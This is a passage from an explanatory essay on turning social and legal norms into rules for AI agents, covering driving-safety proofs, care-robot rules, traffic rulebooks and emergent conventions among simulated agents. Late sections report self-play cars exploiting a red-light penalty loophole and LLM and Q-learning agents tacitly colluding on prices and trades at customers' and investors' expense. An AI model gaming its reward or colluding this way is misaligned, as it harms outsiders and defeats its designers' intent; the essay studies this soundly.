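These values are assumptions that physics does not determine. The front car may well be able to brake harder than 8 m/s², and the car behind cannot know. A very cautious regulator could assume that the front car might stop dead, which would raise the gap to about 65 metres. But if every car is 5 metres long, a lane with 65-metre gaps carries only about 1,020 cars an hour at this speed, compared with about 1,590 with 40-metre gaps and 2,670 with 22-metre gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to fix the parameters, because they define what a driver, human or robotic,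 may assume about everyone else. The values could differ between robotic and human drivers, and between dry roads and ice.

The parameters are therefore a norm in numerical form. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and points out that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. The model also includes similar judgements about fault. For instance, if two cars meet head-on in one lane, the one going the wrong way is expected to brake harder.

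Writing the norm down does not make other drivers share it. Where people usually leave 20 metres, other drivers will probably move into the gap ahead of a car that leaves 40, and the car will have to drop back each time. A regulator who wants the formula to coordinate traffic as well as protect the car using it has to know what local drivers already expect.

### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof because they thought road testing would take too long. They put the fatal accident rate for US drivers at about one per million hours, and assumed that society would expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Demonstrating that the cars match human drivers would take only about 30 million miles, so the argument depends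 heavily on the higher target.

Their proof works by induction, which means showing that if the car is safe at one point, it stays safe until the next. They call a situation "dangerous" when the gap is smaller than the minimum. As soon as that happens, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at no less than *b*<sub>r</sub> until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not set off.

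A moving car with a safe gap can't hit the car in front unless the gap first becomes dangerous, and at that instant the car begins the proper response. The formula gives it just enough room for this response, so it either recovers a safe gap or stops without touching the other car. The same reasoning applies to whatever happens next, so the car never hits the one in front.

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *b*<sub>f</sub> and does not reverse. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it would stop in 20 metres instead of 25, and a rear car that had left the minimum gap and made the weakest permitted response would hit it. The proof also covers only the car's decisions, and assumes that the sensors have measured the gap correctly and that the brakes work, which engineers have to establish by other means. It doesn't rule out every accident, since a car with others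 on every side can't stop them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim only that the car will not cause an accident, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the model.

The need for a proof also limits which norms engineers can include, and they may leave out one that human drivers manage easily because it makes the mathematics too hard. RSS calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest, which keeps both the calculation and the proof manageable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a courtesy rule that a driver should speed up slightly when someone approaches fast from behind. If the car in front were braking at the same time, the two rules would require opposite actions, and engineers would have to analyse all the cars together.

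Other researchers have since checked part of the argument by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove that collisions do not occur. The proof covers movement along the lane but not sideways. The method also extends the proof to program code, so the model can be compared with a simulation. RSS is still in use, and *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run outside the car. If a remote connection raised the response time in the example from 0.5 to 1 second, the minimum gap would grow from about 40 metres to 56.5.

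### Writing rules for a care robot

A robot that looks after someone at home has to respect norms such as privacy and consent, which are harder to measure than a following distance. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a process for turning such norms into rules, called SLEEC rules after the five adjectives in the title. Its running example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and calls for help if the person falls.

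The process has five stages:

1. The developers list what the robot can perceive and do. A camera lets it notice a fall but raises questions of privacy, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should also have a way to call for help.
2. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, users and others turn broad principles into rules. For each principle, they look for something the robot can detect or do that can stand in for it. For example, the user's spoken assent stands in for autonomy.
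3. Software checks the rules for contradictions and gaps, and the same people decide how to fix them.
4. Engineers build the rules into the robot's training data and into guardrails, which are programs that monitor the robot and block forbidden actions. They can change the guardrails without fully retraining the robot.
5. Engineers verify that the design obeys the rules.

If the team can't complete a stage, even after returning to earlier ones, it cancels the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard this as a good outcome, because it keeps a robot that might violate norms out of people's homes.

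Every rule has the form "when this happens, do that", often with a time limit. Defeaters are exceptions that begin with "unless" and either cancel the response or replace it with another. Three of the robot's rules are:

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied, in which case remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | – |
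| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes |

### Finding contradictions before the robot is in use

R2 and R3 can conflict. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, so R3 forbids an emergency call for four minutes. If the smoke alarm sounds one minute later, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot can't obey both rules. Contradictory instructions can be deadly. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen after a controller told one crew to descend while the plane's onboard warning system signalled them to climb.

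Whether the robot's rules conflict depends on when the alarm sounds:

| Alarm sounds at | Call due by | With a 4-minute ban | With a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | Conflict | Call between minutes 1 and 2 |
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | Conflict | Call between minutes 1 and 3 |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | Call only at the moment the ban ends | Call between minutes 2 and 4 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Call between minutes 4 and 5 | Call between minutes 3 and 5 |

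A person reading the rules could easily miss this conflict, because it arises only if a fall, a refusal and an alarm occur within about two minutes. A model checker finds it by working through every sequence of events that a formal model allows. Calinescu and colleagues describe a tool that translates the rules into tock-CSP, a language in which an event named "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker called FDR then searches the translation. One of the sequences is a fall, a refusal, one tock and a smoke alarm. After that sequence, calling by minute 3 breaks R3 and not calling breaks R2. The tool also detects when a rule is redundant because obeying another rule always satisfies it.

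To resolve the conflict, Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. The robot then has time to call, because R2 always allows two minutes. But the change also weakens the person's refusal when there is no fire, since R3 no longer prevents the call after one minute. And if the alarm sounds just as the person falls, R3 still delays the call by a minute. An exception for smoke alarms would avoid both problems. Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm priority when they describe the guardrails, but their revised rule omits this exception. The checker can confirm that two rules are compatible, but people still have to judge whether the compromise is good.

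A second tool, LEGOS, analyses the whole set of rules together. The team gives it a list of behaviours the robot must avoid and a list of functions it must be able to perform. The rules are insufficient if they permit any of those behaviours, and over-restrictive if they prevent any of those functions. R3 turned out to be over-restrictive. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule would forbid the robot from calling for help for them. The revised version forbids the call only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether there is a reply.

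Insufficiency is the opposite fault. If the person refuses help and loses consciousness ten minutes later, the revised R3 does not require the robot to ask again, so the robot could leave the person lying there. LEGOS could detect this only if somebody had listed the case as a behaviour to avoid.

In the last stage, engineers check a model of the robot against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a design that lets the robot finish its current task before it deals with an emergency. The verification tool produced a sequence in which the robot was fetching ingredients when the person fell, and called for help only after five minutes, although R3 allows four. Engineers can see from the sequence exactly what went wrong, which they might not learn from a failed test in a real kitchen. But in the model, the event "person on the floor" simply occurs, while a real robot has to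 recognise it with a camera. A robot could therefore pass verification and still leave someone on the floor because its camera missed the fall.

### Traffic law in temporal logic

Engineers often write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. A speed limit becomes "always, speed is below the limit", and reaching a destination becomes "eventually, the car is in the target area". A computer can then check a recorded or planned journey against the formula at every moment. With signal temporal logic, a common variant, it can also measure how badly the journey breaks the rule.

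Some informal expectations can take the same form. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, formalise 19 driving objectives, one of which requires a car to acknowledge pedestrians and cyclists:

always, (approach speed > *V* and predicted distance < *D*) → acceleration < *A*

The rule requires the car to slow down by a certain amount if it is heading quickly towards a pedestrian and is predicted to come close to them soon. The pedestrian can see it slowing, which provides some of the acknowledgement between people and machines that Feltovich and colleagues wanted. As with RSS, someone has to choose values for *V*, *D* and *A*.

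Engineers have formalised only part of any real traffic code. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) that no research had yet provided a consistent set of machine-readable rules for any one driving domain. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a system on three rules, using recordings from German motorways. A count of formal rules can also overstate how much law they cover. Chang and colleagues call their 19 objectives the most extensive collection so far, but these include passenger comfort and leave out much of the law. The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) has 25 rules, but those for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that no car can violate, and its rule on yielding is a rough test of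 speed and proximity.

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, found 310 provisions in four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard. They consider it laborious to translate such provisions into logic by hand and costly to update the result, which is the drafting cost that Kaplow weighs against the benefits of a rule. They use a language model instead. Their system describes a traffic scene with tags from a list of 227, such as "T-intersection", finds the provisions that apply to those tags, and extracts what the car must and must not do.

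They compared the output with requirements derived by hand for 896 combinations of tags. On a word-overlap measure from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour, while the same language model without this help scored 0.23 and 0.15. The improvement is large, but the scores are still well below what a safety case needs. If the system misreads a provision, a model checker can prove that the car follows the incorrect rule without revealing the error.

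Recent research offers no general rate for how often human drivers break the formal version of the law. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings from signalised intersections in several Chinese cities, labels offences such as running red lights, riding the wrong way and crossing outside the crosswalk. The rates of these offences vary greatly by location, and the paper concludes that a driverless car can't assume the people around it follow the rules.

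An automated car's compliance partly depends on whether other road users follow the rules. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that an automated vehicle can fully control whether it complies, unless other road users break the rules. Ma and Yu (2023) report results consistent with this exception in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*. Their system raised a vehicle's compliance rate from about 14% to 84% and reduced what they call active violations to zero. Other vehicles may well have caused the remaining violations, for example by cutting in and leaving too small a gap.

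The evidence on machines is better. Jian and colleagues installed their system as a monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a national competition in China and tested them in 15 situations that mixed virtual traffic with real roads. More than half of the vehicles failed to yield properly to those with priority, such as pedestrians at marked crossings and emergency vehicles, and 85% illegally crossed or straddled lane markings. The situations were designed to provoke violations, so these figures don't measure how often the vehicles would break the law in ordinary traffic. Jian and colleagues suspect that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid, without representing who has priority.

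A high violation rate can also mean that the formal rule is wrong. Chang and colleagues tried two versions of the rule that a car must stay on the correct side of the road, one applying to the whole car and the other only to its centre. Switching between them changed which of two trajectories ranked higher in 69 comparisons and changed which rule decided the result in 171. If engineers found that most human drivers broke one of these versions, they would have to ask whether the drivers were breaking the law or the formula misstated it.

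### Deciding which rule gives way

Twenty-five rules make 300 pairs, and a list of defeaters for every pair that might conflict would be hard to write and even harder to read. A rulebook avoids the need for this list by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed this approach at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Under each rule, every possible outcome has a score, which is zero if the car complies and rises with the severity of the violation.

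The scores matter because a car that has to break a rule should break it as little as possible. If a rule gave every speed above 45 km/h a score of 1, then 46 km/h would score no better than 90 km/h for a car that had to exceed the limit. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the time spent above the limit by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes as hard as it can.

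One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on some higher-ranked rule. For example, if an obstacle appears too late for the car to stop and the only way round it is across a double line, the car crosses the line because avoiding collisions ranks higher. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* describes the same exception, as long as the manoeuvre does not cause another crash.

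A ranking can also be left incomplete. Censi and colleagues describe a car that has an obstacle ahead and more time to react:

| Path | Obstacle blocks the car | Car leaves its lane | Car comes too close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the obstacle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| Go around, across the lane line | No | Yes | No |

If avoiding a blockage ranks highest, staying behind the obstacle is the worst choice. But choosing between squeezing past it and going around it still requires someone to rank lane-keeping against clearance. Some rules may be impossible to rank against each other, and *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example. Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulators set the priorities after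 public debate and let developers settle whatever remains open.

They also suggest that the car could learn details from recordings of local traffic, such as how much clearance to leave. Safety rules would stay at the top of the ranking, so a bad local habit could not override them. A rulebook can therefore combine specified and learned norms and make clear which prevails. This works only if designers put the right rules at the top. If they rank clearance from cyclists among the local customs, the car could learn to pass cyclists dangerously close.

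The drawback of strict ranking is that no improvement on a lower rule can make up for even a slight loss on a higher one. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. Under the same ranking, the car would choose a severe crash that was somebody else's fault over a minor one that was its own. That might reduce the manufacturer's liability, but the people in the crash would probably prefer the minor one.

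Chang and colleagues tested how well a ranked set of driving rules matches human judgement. Their 19 rules could be ordered in more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways, so they sorted the rules into groups and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules first. They then tested this rulebook on a dataset in which people had compared pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios. It agreed with the majority in 80.9% of cases, which is close to the limit set by human disagreement, since the typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time. When they chose the best order separately for each scenario, keeping safety first, agreement rose to 86%. The remaining 14% must come from something other than the order of the groups, such as how the researchers worded the rules or inconsistency among the annotators.

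### Can rules capture the spirit of a norm?

One scenario in the same study, in which several pedestrians walk close to a car, illustrates a possible objection to written rules. Under the default rulebook, the car should swerve or change lanes, because this left the most clearance. Most annotators preferred it to keep its course. The pedestrians had chosen to come close, and a car that stays in its lane is easier for them to predict. Clearance is meant to keep people safe, but following the rule precisely here would have made the car harder to avoid.

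Like Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, Calinescu and colleagues accept that nobody can write rules for every circumstance, but their method does not depend on complete rules. The team can state the exceptions it knows about as defeaters, and checking can reveal others, as it did with the unconscious person. Chang and colleagues dealt with the pedestrians in a similar way, by ranking predictability above clearance in that scenario. They also suggest that a future version could distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause. In both cases, because the rule was written down, the engineers could see the mistake and correct it without retraining the whole system.

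Adding exceptions is a good answer to the claim that rules are too rigid to follow a norm's purpose, but it works only for exceptions that somebody can recognise and a machine can detect. A robot that can't tell whether someone is responsive can't apply the exception for an unconscious person. Exceptions also multiply the cases that people have to judge, since two yes-or-no conditions produce four combinations and ten produce 1,024. A computer can easily check them all for contradictions, but it can't decide what the robot ought to do in each.

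Revising the rules is harder once the robot is in use, because it will meet people whose preferences or customs its designers did not know about. Calinescu and colleagues want the robot to adapt to these people, but consider this an unsolved problem because the formal guarantees cover the rules that engineers checked and do not automatically extend to rules it adopts later.

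## Simulations in which agents form their own conventions

A care robot that learns new rules from the people around it still starts with rules its designers wrote. In a simulation, researchers can leave out these initial rules, let many agents interact and watch which conventions develop.

### How a shared name takes over

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the naming game, a standard test of how conventions form. At each step, the program picks two of 24 agents at random and shows them the same ten letters in varying order. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember only their last five encounters. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so the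 agents have no reason to aim for a letter that everyone uses.

The groups still settled on a single letter. Groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did so within 15 rounds of the whole population, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus, in about as many rounds, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

The process depends on what agents do after a success or a failure. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents that had matched in their first encounter repeated the letter 99.4% of the time, and those that had failed switched letters 97.3% of the time. This alone would not change how many agents use each letter, because two agents that mismatch swap letters. Those numbers shift because agents remember more than one encounter. Suppose, as a simplification, that every agent plays whichever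 letter most of its last five partners used. If 60% of the group uses M, there is about a 68% chance that most of an agent's five random partners used M. Once 68% use M, the chance rises to 81%, and then to 95%, so a small lead that arose by luck soon becomes a consensus.

But the convention a group settles on isn't only a matter of luck. When Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose between Q and M 10,000 times, they picked M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin. By their third encounter, they picked it 56.3% of the time. The agents treated mirror-image histories differently. After playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M next in 85% of cases, but after the reverse history it chose Q in only 45%. Llama 3 agents were also neutral at the start, yet all 40 groups of them settled on M. The effect is weaker for some pairs of letters. Only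 24 of 40 groups settled on F over J, which chance could easily produce.

Because of this collective bias, a developer who tests one copy of a system and finds no preference can't conclude that a thousand copies interacting with each other will have none.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding agents that always played the other letter. In an earlier experiment with human groups, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. For language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. At the low end, one such agent was enough to overturn the convention in a Llama 3 group of 48. Llama 3.1 groups that started with a consensus on Q abandoned it without any such agents. The Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory than the others, so the models are not strictly comparable. Even so, the wide range is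 a concern for anyone who relies on such a convention, because an attacker who controlled one agent might be able to change what all the others do.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions were emergent. They object that the simulation code favours the last letter that matched, which makes later matches more likely. They also suspect that the training data described such games and that the models were reproducing the known result. When they showed 14 models the rules and asked what the setup resembled, most identified a coordination game and correctly said that the best move after a success is to repeat it, though fewer predicted how the whole group would converge.

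Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the code follows the usual form of the game. They also found that every model they asked identified it as a game for only two players. An agent that knew only the two-player solution would keep using the first letter that worked, and since different pairs start with different letters, the group would never agree. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a few stubborn agents can reverse a consensus.

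The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points, but it can't show that agents with no knowledge of coordination games would also have converged. That gap matters to anyone who wants to use language models as stand-ins for people. It matters less to engineers, who have to deal with a convention whether or not training data helped the agents reach it.

### Road rules that nobody wrote

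In the naming game, the letters are interchangeable and agents lose only points when they fail to match. In *Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) tested whether something closer to traffic law could arise in the same way. They rewarded simulated cars for reaching a destination and penalised them for hitting anything or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for jerky control and slow progress. The reward included no terms for lanes or traffic lights. Cars approaching a junction received a number from the signal, but no information about what it meant.

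The cars learned to stop at one value of the signal and go at another, and the researchers had to watch them drive to find out which value meant stop. The signal was useful only because each car could rely on the others to act on it too.

Whether such rules appeared depended on how crowded the road was and how well the cars could sense their surroundings. A lone car ignored the signals, and violations became rarer as the researchers added traffic. A few cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, while eight kept to the right in two lanes. Cars that randomly lost a quarter or half of their distance readings kept to lanes more consistently than cars with perfect sensors, but those that lost three quarters failed to learn properly.

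This agrees with Shoham and Tennenholtz's result that robots with better perception need fewer rules. A car that detects every gap can cross safely on red, so it gains little by waiting. But a pedestrian who steps out relying on the signal doesn't know that the car has found a gap. Cars trained only to travel quickly and avoid collisions might obey signals less as their sensors improve, and people would find them harder to predict.

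### Self-play on a large scale

Both experiments used a form of self-play, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play on a much larger scale in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. They trained one small neural network to control cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. In under ten days, on a single machine with eight graphics processors, the network drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

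The reward was more detailed than in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Agents earned reward for reaching their goals and for staying centred in and aligned with their lane, and lost it for colliding, running red lights or stop signs, and accelerating or jerking too hard. The weight on each term varied at random from agent to agent, and no agent could see another's weights. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against traffic, so the network had to learn to cope with all of them.

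Norms about lanes and red lights were therefore specified in this simulation. The cars learned behaviour that traffic law leaves open, such as taking turns to merge, negotiating junctions without signals and clearing gridlock. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes into one. After about 3 million kilometres of training, cars in the far lane still often failed to merge, but after 90 million kilometres every car got through without incident.

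The network outperformed the previous best system on each of three public benchmarks, even though each of those systems had specialised in one benchmark. On Waymax, which is built from recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team counted only five as both avoidable and the network's fault. In Waymax, a simple car-following formula moves the other cars along the paths of recorded drivers, so the network was not negotiating with people, although the abstract describes it as driving "amidst human drivers".

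Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, which they compare with 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash in the United States. But every simulated road user ran the same network, with its settings adjusted to put safety first, so the figure measures how well copies of that network coordinate with each other. It also covers only the dangers that the simulator can produce, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that they largely left out perception. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended self-play to simulated camera images.

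In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu found that the results of self-play depend heavily on the details of the setup. They trained networks similar to Gigaflow's but smaller on a map of Tartu, with 57 to 630 years of driving. On three sets of test routes in the CARLA simulator, their networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, where Gigaflow had scored between 92 and 99.

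The cars' reward included no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the map did not distinguish them from the far more common yield signs. The cars learned to yield at them. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations that the team watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In another 24%, the car stopped for someone, but before or after the line. In both groups, the emergent norm seems sensible, and many human drivers would recognise it. In the remaining 14%, the car did not stop and created a dangerous situation.

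The team also inspected 110 red-light violations. Most occurred because the two simulators define the offence differently, but in about 16% the car swerved into the oncoming lane to get around the line that triggered the penalty. The boat that circled its targets exploited the same kind of loophole.

### Conventions that people do not share

Self-play works well in chess because one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that its own copy cannot beat is strong against anyone. In a coordination problem, a strategy's value depends on how well it fits the partner's. At a pedestrian crossing, "car first" and "pedestrian first" work equally well if both sides follow the same one. An agent that plays both sides will settle on one of them and score well, even if people use the other.

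Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that an agent rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Subtler mismatches can also stop traffic. In the Tartu team's tests, a car would sometimes pull out to overtake while another was coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to resolve the standoff. The other car was following rules written by someone else, and the trained car had never needed a way out of that situation when driving with copies of itself.

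One laborious remedy is to keep adding terms to the reward until the behaviour looks right. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow. The alternative is to keep the agent's behaviour close to examples of human driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried this in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), but a slow simulator limited them to 200 scenarios and 140 million training steps, compared with 20 billion steps in the 2026 experiment.

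It has two stages. First, the researchers fit a model to a small sample of human driving, so that it predicts how likely a person would be to take each action in a given situation. They then freeze this model, called the anchor, and train a new agent by self-play. The agent earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road, and it also pays a penalty for straying from the anchor:

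total loss = self-play loss + *λ* × (distance from the anchor)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows quickly when the agent rarely does what people usually do. If people brake 90% of the time in some situation and otherwise keep going, the distance is zero for an agent that also brakes 90% of the time, 0.37 for one that brakes half the time, and 1.76 for one that brakes 10% of the time. The factor *λ* sets how much the distance counts. Two conventions that earn the same reward now receive different penalties, so training favours the one that people already follow.

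Cornelisse and colleagues compared this method with pure self-play and with SMART, a model that imitates recorded driving. They used 10,000 scenarios that were not in any system's training data, taken from recordings by the driverless-car company Waymo.

| | Pure self-play | Self-play with an anchor | SMART (imitation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human driving data** | None | 30 minutes | 52 days |
| **At-fault collisions with replayed human traffic** | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
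| **Collisions among its own copies** | 1.0% | 0.2% | 6.1% |
| **Left the road in replayed traffic** | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, although the car left the road more often. The remaining collisions were also milder. About 50 of the pure self-play agent's 213 at-fault collisions had an impact severity above 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of the anchored agent's 62. The anchored agent kept a greater distance and yielded more at junctions. The pure self-play agent had learned to hurry because the training method gives more weight to earlier rewards.

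Each scenario lasts nine seconds, so 10,000 of them amount to 25 hours of driving. If human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate, a test of this size is too small to measure the rate of fatal accidents. On the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

The human traffic in these tests is also recorded, so each road user repeats the same movements whatever the car does. A replayed pedestrian can't wait when the car edges forward, or learn over several weeks that it always stops. The results show that the anchored agent fits in better with recorded human behaviour, but not that people would understand it or adjust to it. Testing that would take experiments with live participants. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is an open question whether the results carry over to real roads.

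Other researchers disagree about how much human data to use. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation keeps an agent from exploring beyond recorded behaviour. *SHRED* (2026) uses no demonstrations and instead gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists separate rewards and ways of moving.

The objection is a good one where recorded drivers are careless, since an anchor fitted to a city where people run red lights would pull the agent towards running them. But when the agent is choosing between equally safe conventions, the purpose of the anchor is to keep it close to what people do. A rulebook that ranks safety above human habits, as Censi and colleagues proposed, would allow for both cases.

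### When a convention harms outsiders

So far, success has meant that the agents coordinated, but in some markets agents coordinate at the expense of everyone else. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week if both charge a high price and 5 if both charge a low one. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 that week. If the rival responds with low prices for the next three weeks, the undercutter gains 5 and then loses 15. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate, so customers pay more.

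Sellers who agree to keep prices high are breaking competition law in most countries. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that software can keep prices high without an agreement. The pricing programs in the study used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how much each possible price will earn, given the most recent prices. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

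The programs in this experiment needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, trying random and often unprofitable prices, which few real firms would tolerate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) largely removed that objection in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which GPT-4 agents set prices in a similar simulated market. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans that it could read in the next round. Within 300 rounds, the agents were charging well above the competitive price.

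The agents' instructions said nothing about collusion, but small changes in wording had a large effect on prices. Agents told to focus on long-run profit charged more than agents whose instructions also mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Concern about price wars may explain the difference, since agents that kept prices high wrote more in their plans about avoiding one. A company could therefore lead its agents to keep prices high with an ordinary business instruction, and a regulator who read it would find nothing unlawful.

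Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found a similar pattern among simulated traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several traders know something about an asset's true value. If each of them trades heavily on it, the price soon reflects what they know and their profit disappears, so they earn more as a group by trading less. Q-learning programs learned to do this without communicating, and their profits rose above the competitive level. Those gains come from the investors on the other side of their trades, and the price becomes a less accurate guide to the asset's value.

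The restraint has two possible causes. When there is little random trading to obscure the price, each program can detect from price movements that another has traded too heavily, and it retaliates as the pricing programs did. When there is a lot of random trading, the programs can't detect this, but they still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. A program that loses money on heavy trading through bad luck lowers its estimate of that strategy's profit and stops using it, so it never corrects the estimate. After good luck, it keeps trading heavily until further results bring the estimate back down to the true level. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and all the programs become too cautious in the same way.

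Only the first of these is a convention, because in it each program's restraint depends on what the others will do. The second also costs other investors money, but a regulator who looked for retaliation would miss it.

All three simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. They have a few sellers or traders that use the same kind of program, demand or asset values that follow a fixed pattern, and no newcomers to undercut a high price. Customers can't organise or complain. The use of similar programs may be less artificial than it looks, because real competitors may well buy their software from the same supplier or build it on the same language model. The stable conditions are harder to justify, because a program that has learned to punish one rival in a steady market may not be able to do so when costs, products and rivals keep changing.

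These experiments therefore show that collusion can arise without anyone intending it, and how it arises, but not how often. The same is true of more speculative work such as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), which includes tacit collusion among energy traders in a scenario about an electricity grid run by AI agents. Measuring how common collusion is would require price and trading records from real markets and a way to tell which participants were programs.

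## Laboratory experiments with people and AI agents

Researchers usually study how people and AI agents adjust to each other by having them play games in which they lose points if they fail to coordinate, but nobody gets hurt.

### Sharing a kitchen with an AI agent

Many of these experiments use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Both players get the same points for each delivery, so neither gains by working against the other, but they have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way.

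In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play a cooking game set in five kitchens. Some agents trained by self-play and others with a model of human play, fitted to recordings of about 16 games between people in each kitchen. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a simulated person. The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one type of agent in the five kitchens. Agents trained with the human model outscored the others in three kitchens and were about level with the best of the others in the remaining two.

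The self-play agents had formed conventions that people didn't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. The agents usually expected one direction for each part of the task, and if a person came the other way, they kept bumping into that person until the person gave in. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, and would stand waiting for the person to deliver soup from it while the person was filling the bottom one.

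The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits. For example, they noticed that an agent carrying soup always took the same route to the counter, so they moved out of its way. This raised the score, but only the people were adjusting.

### What has changed since 2019

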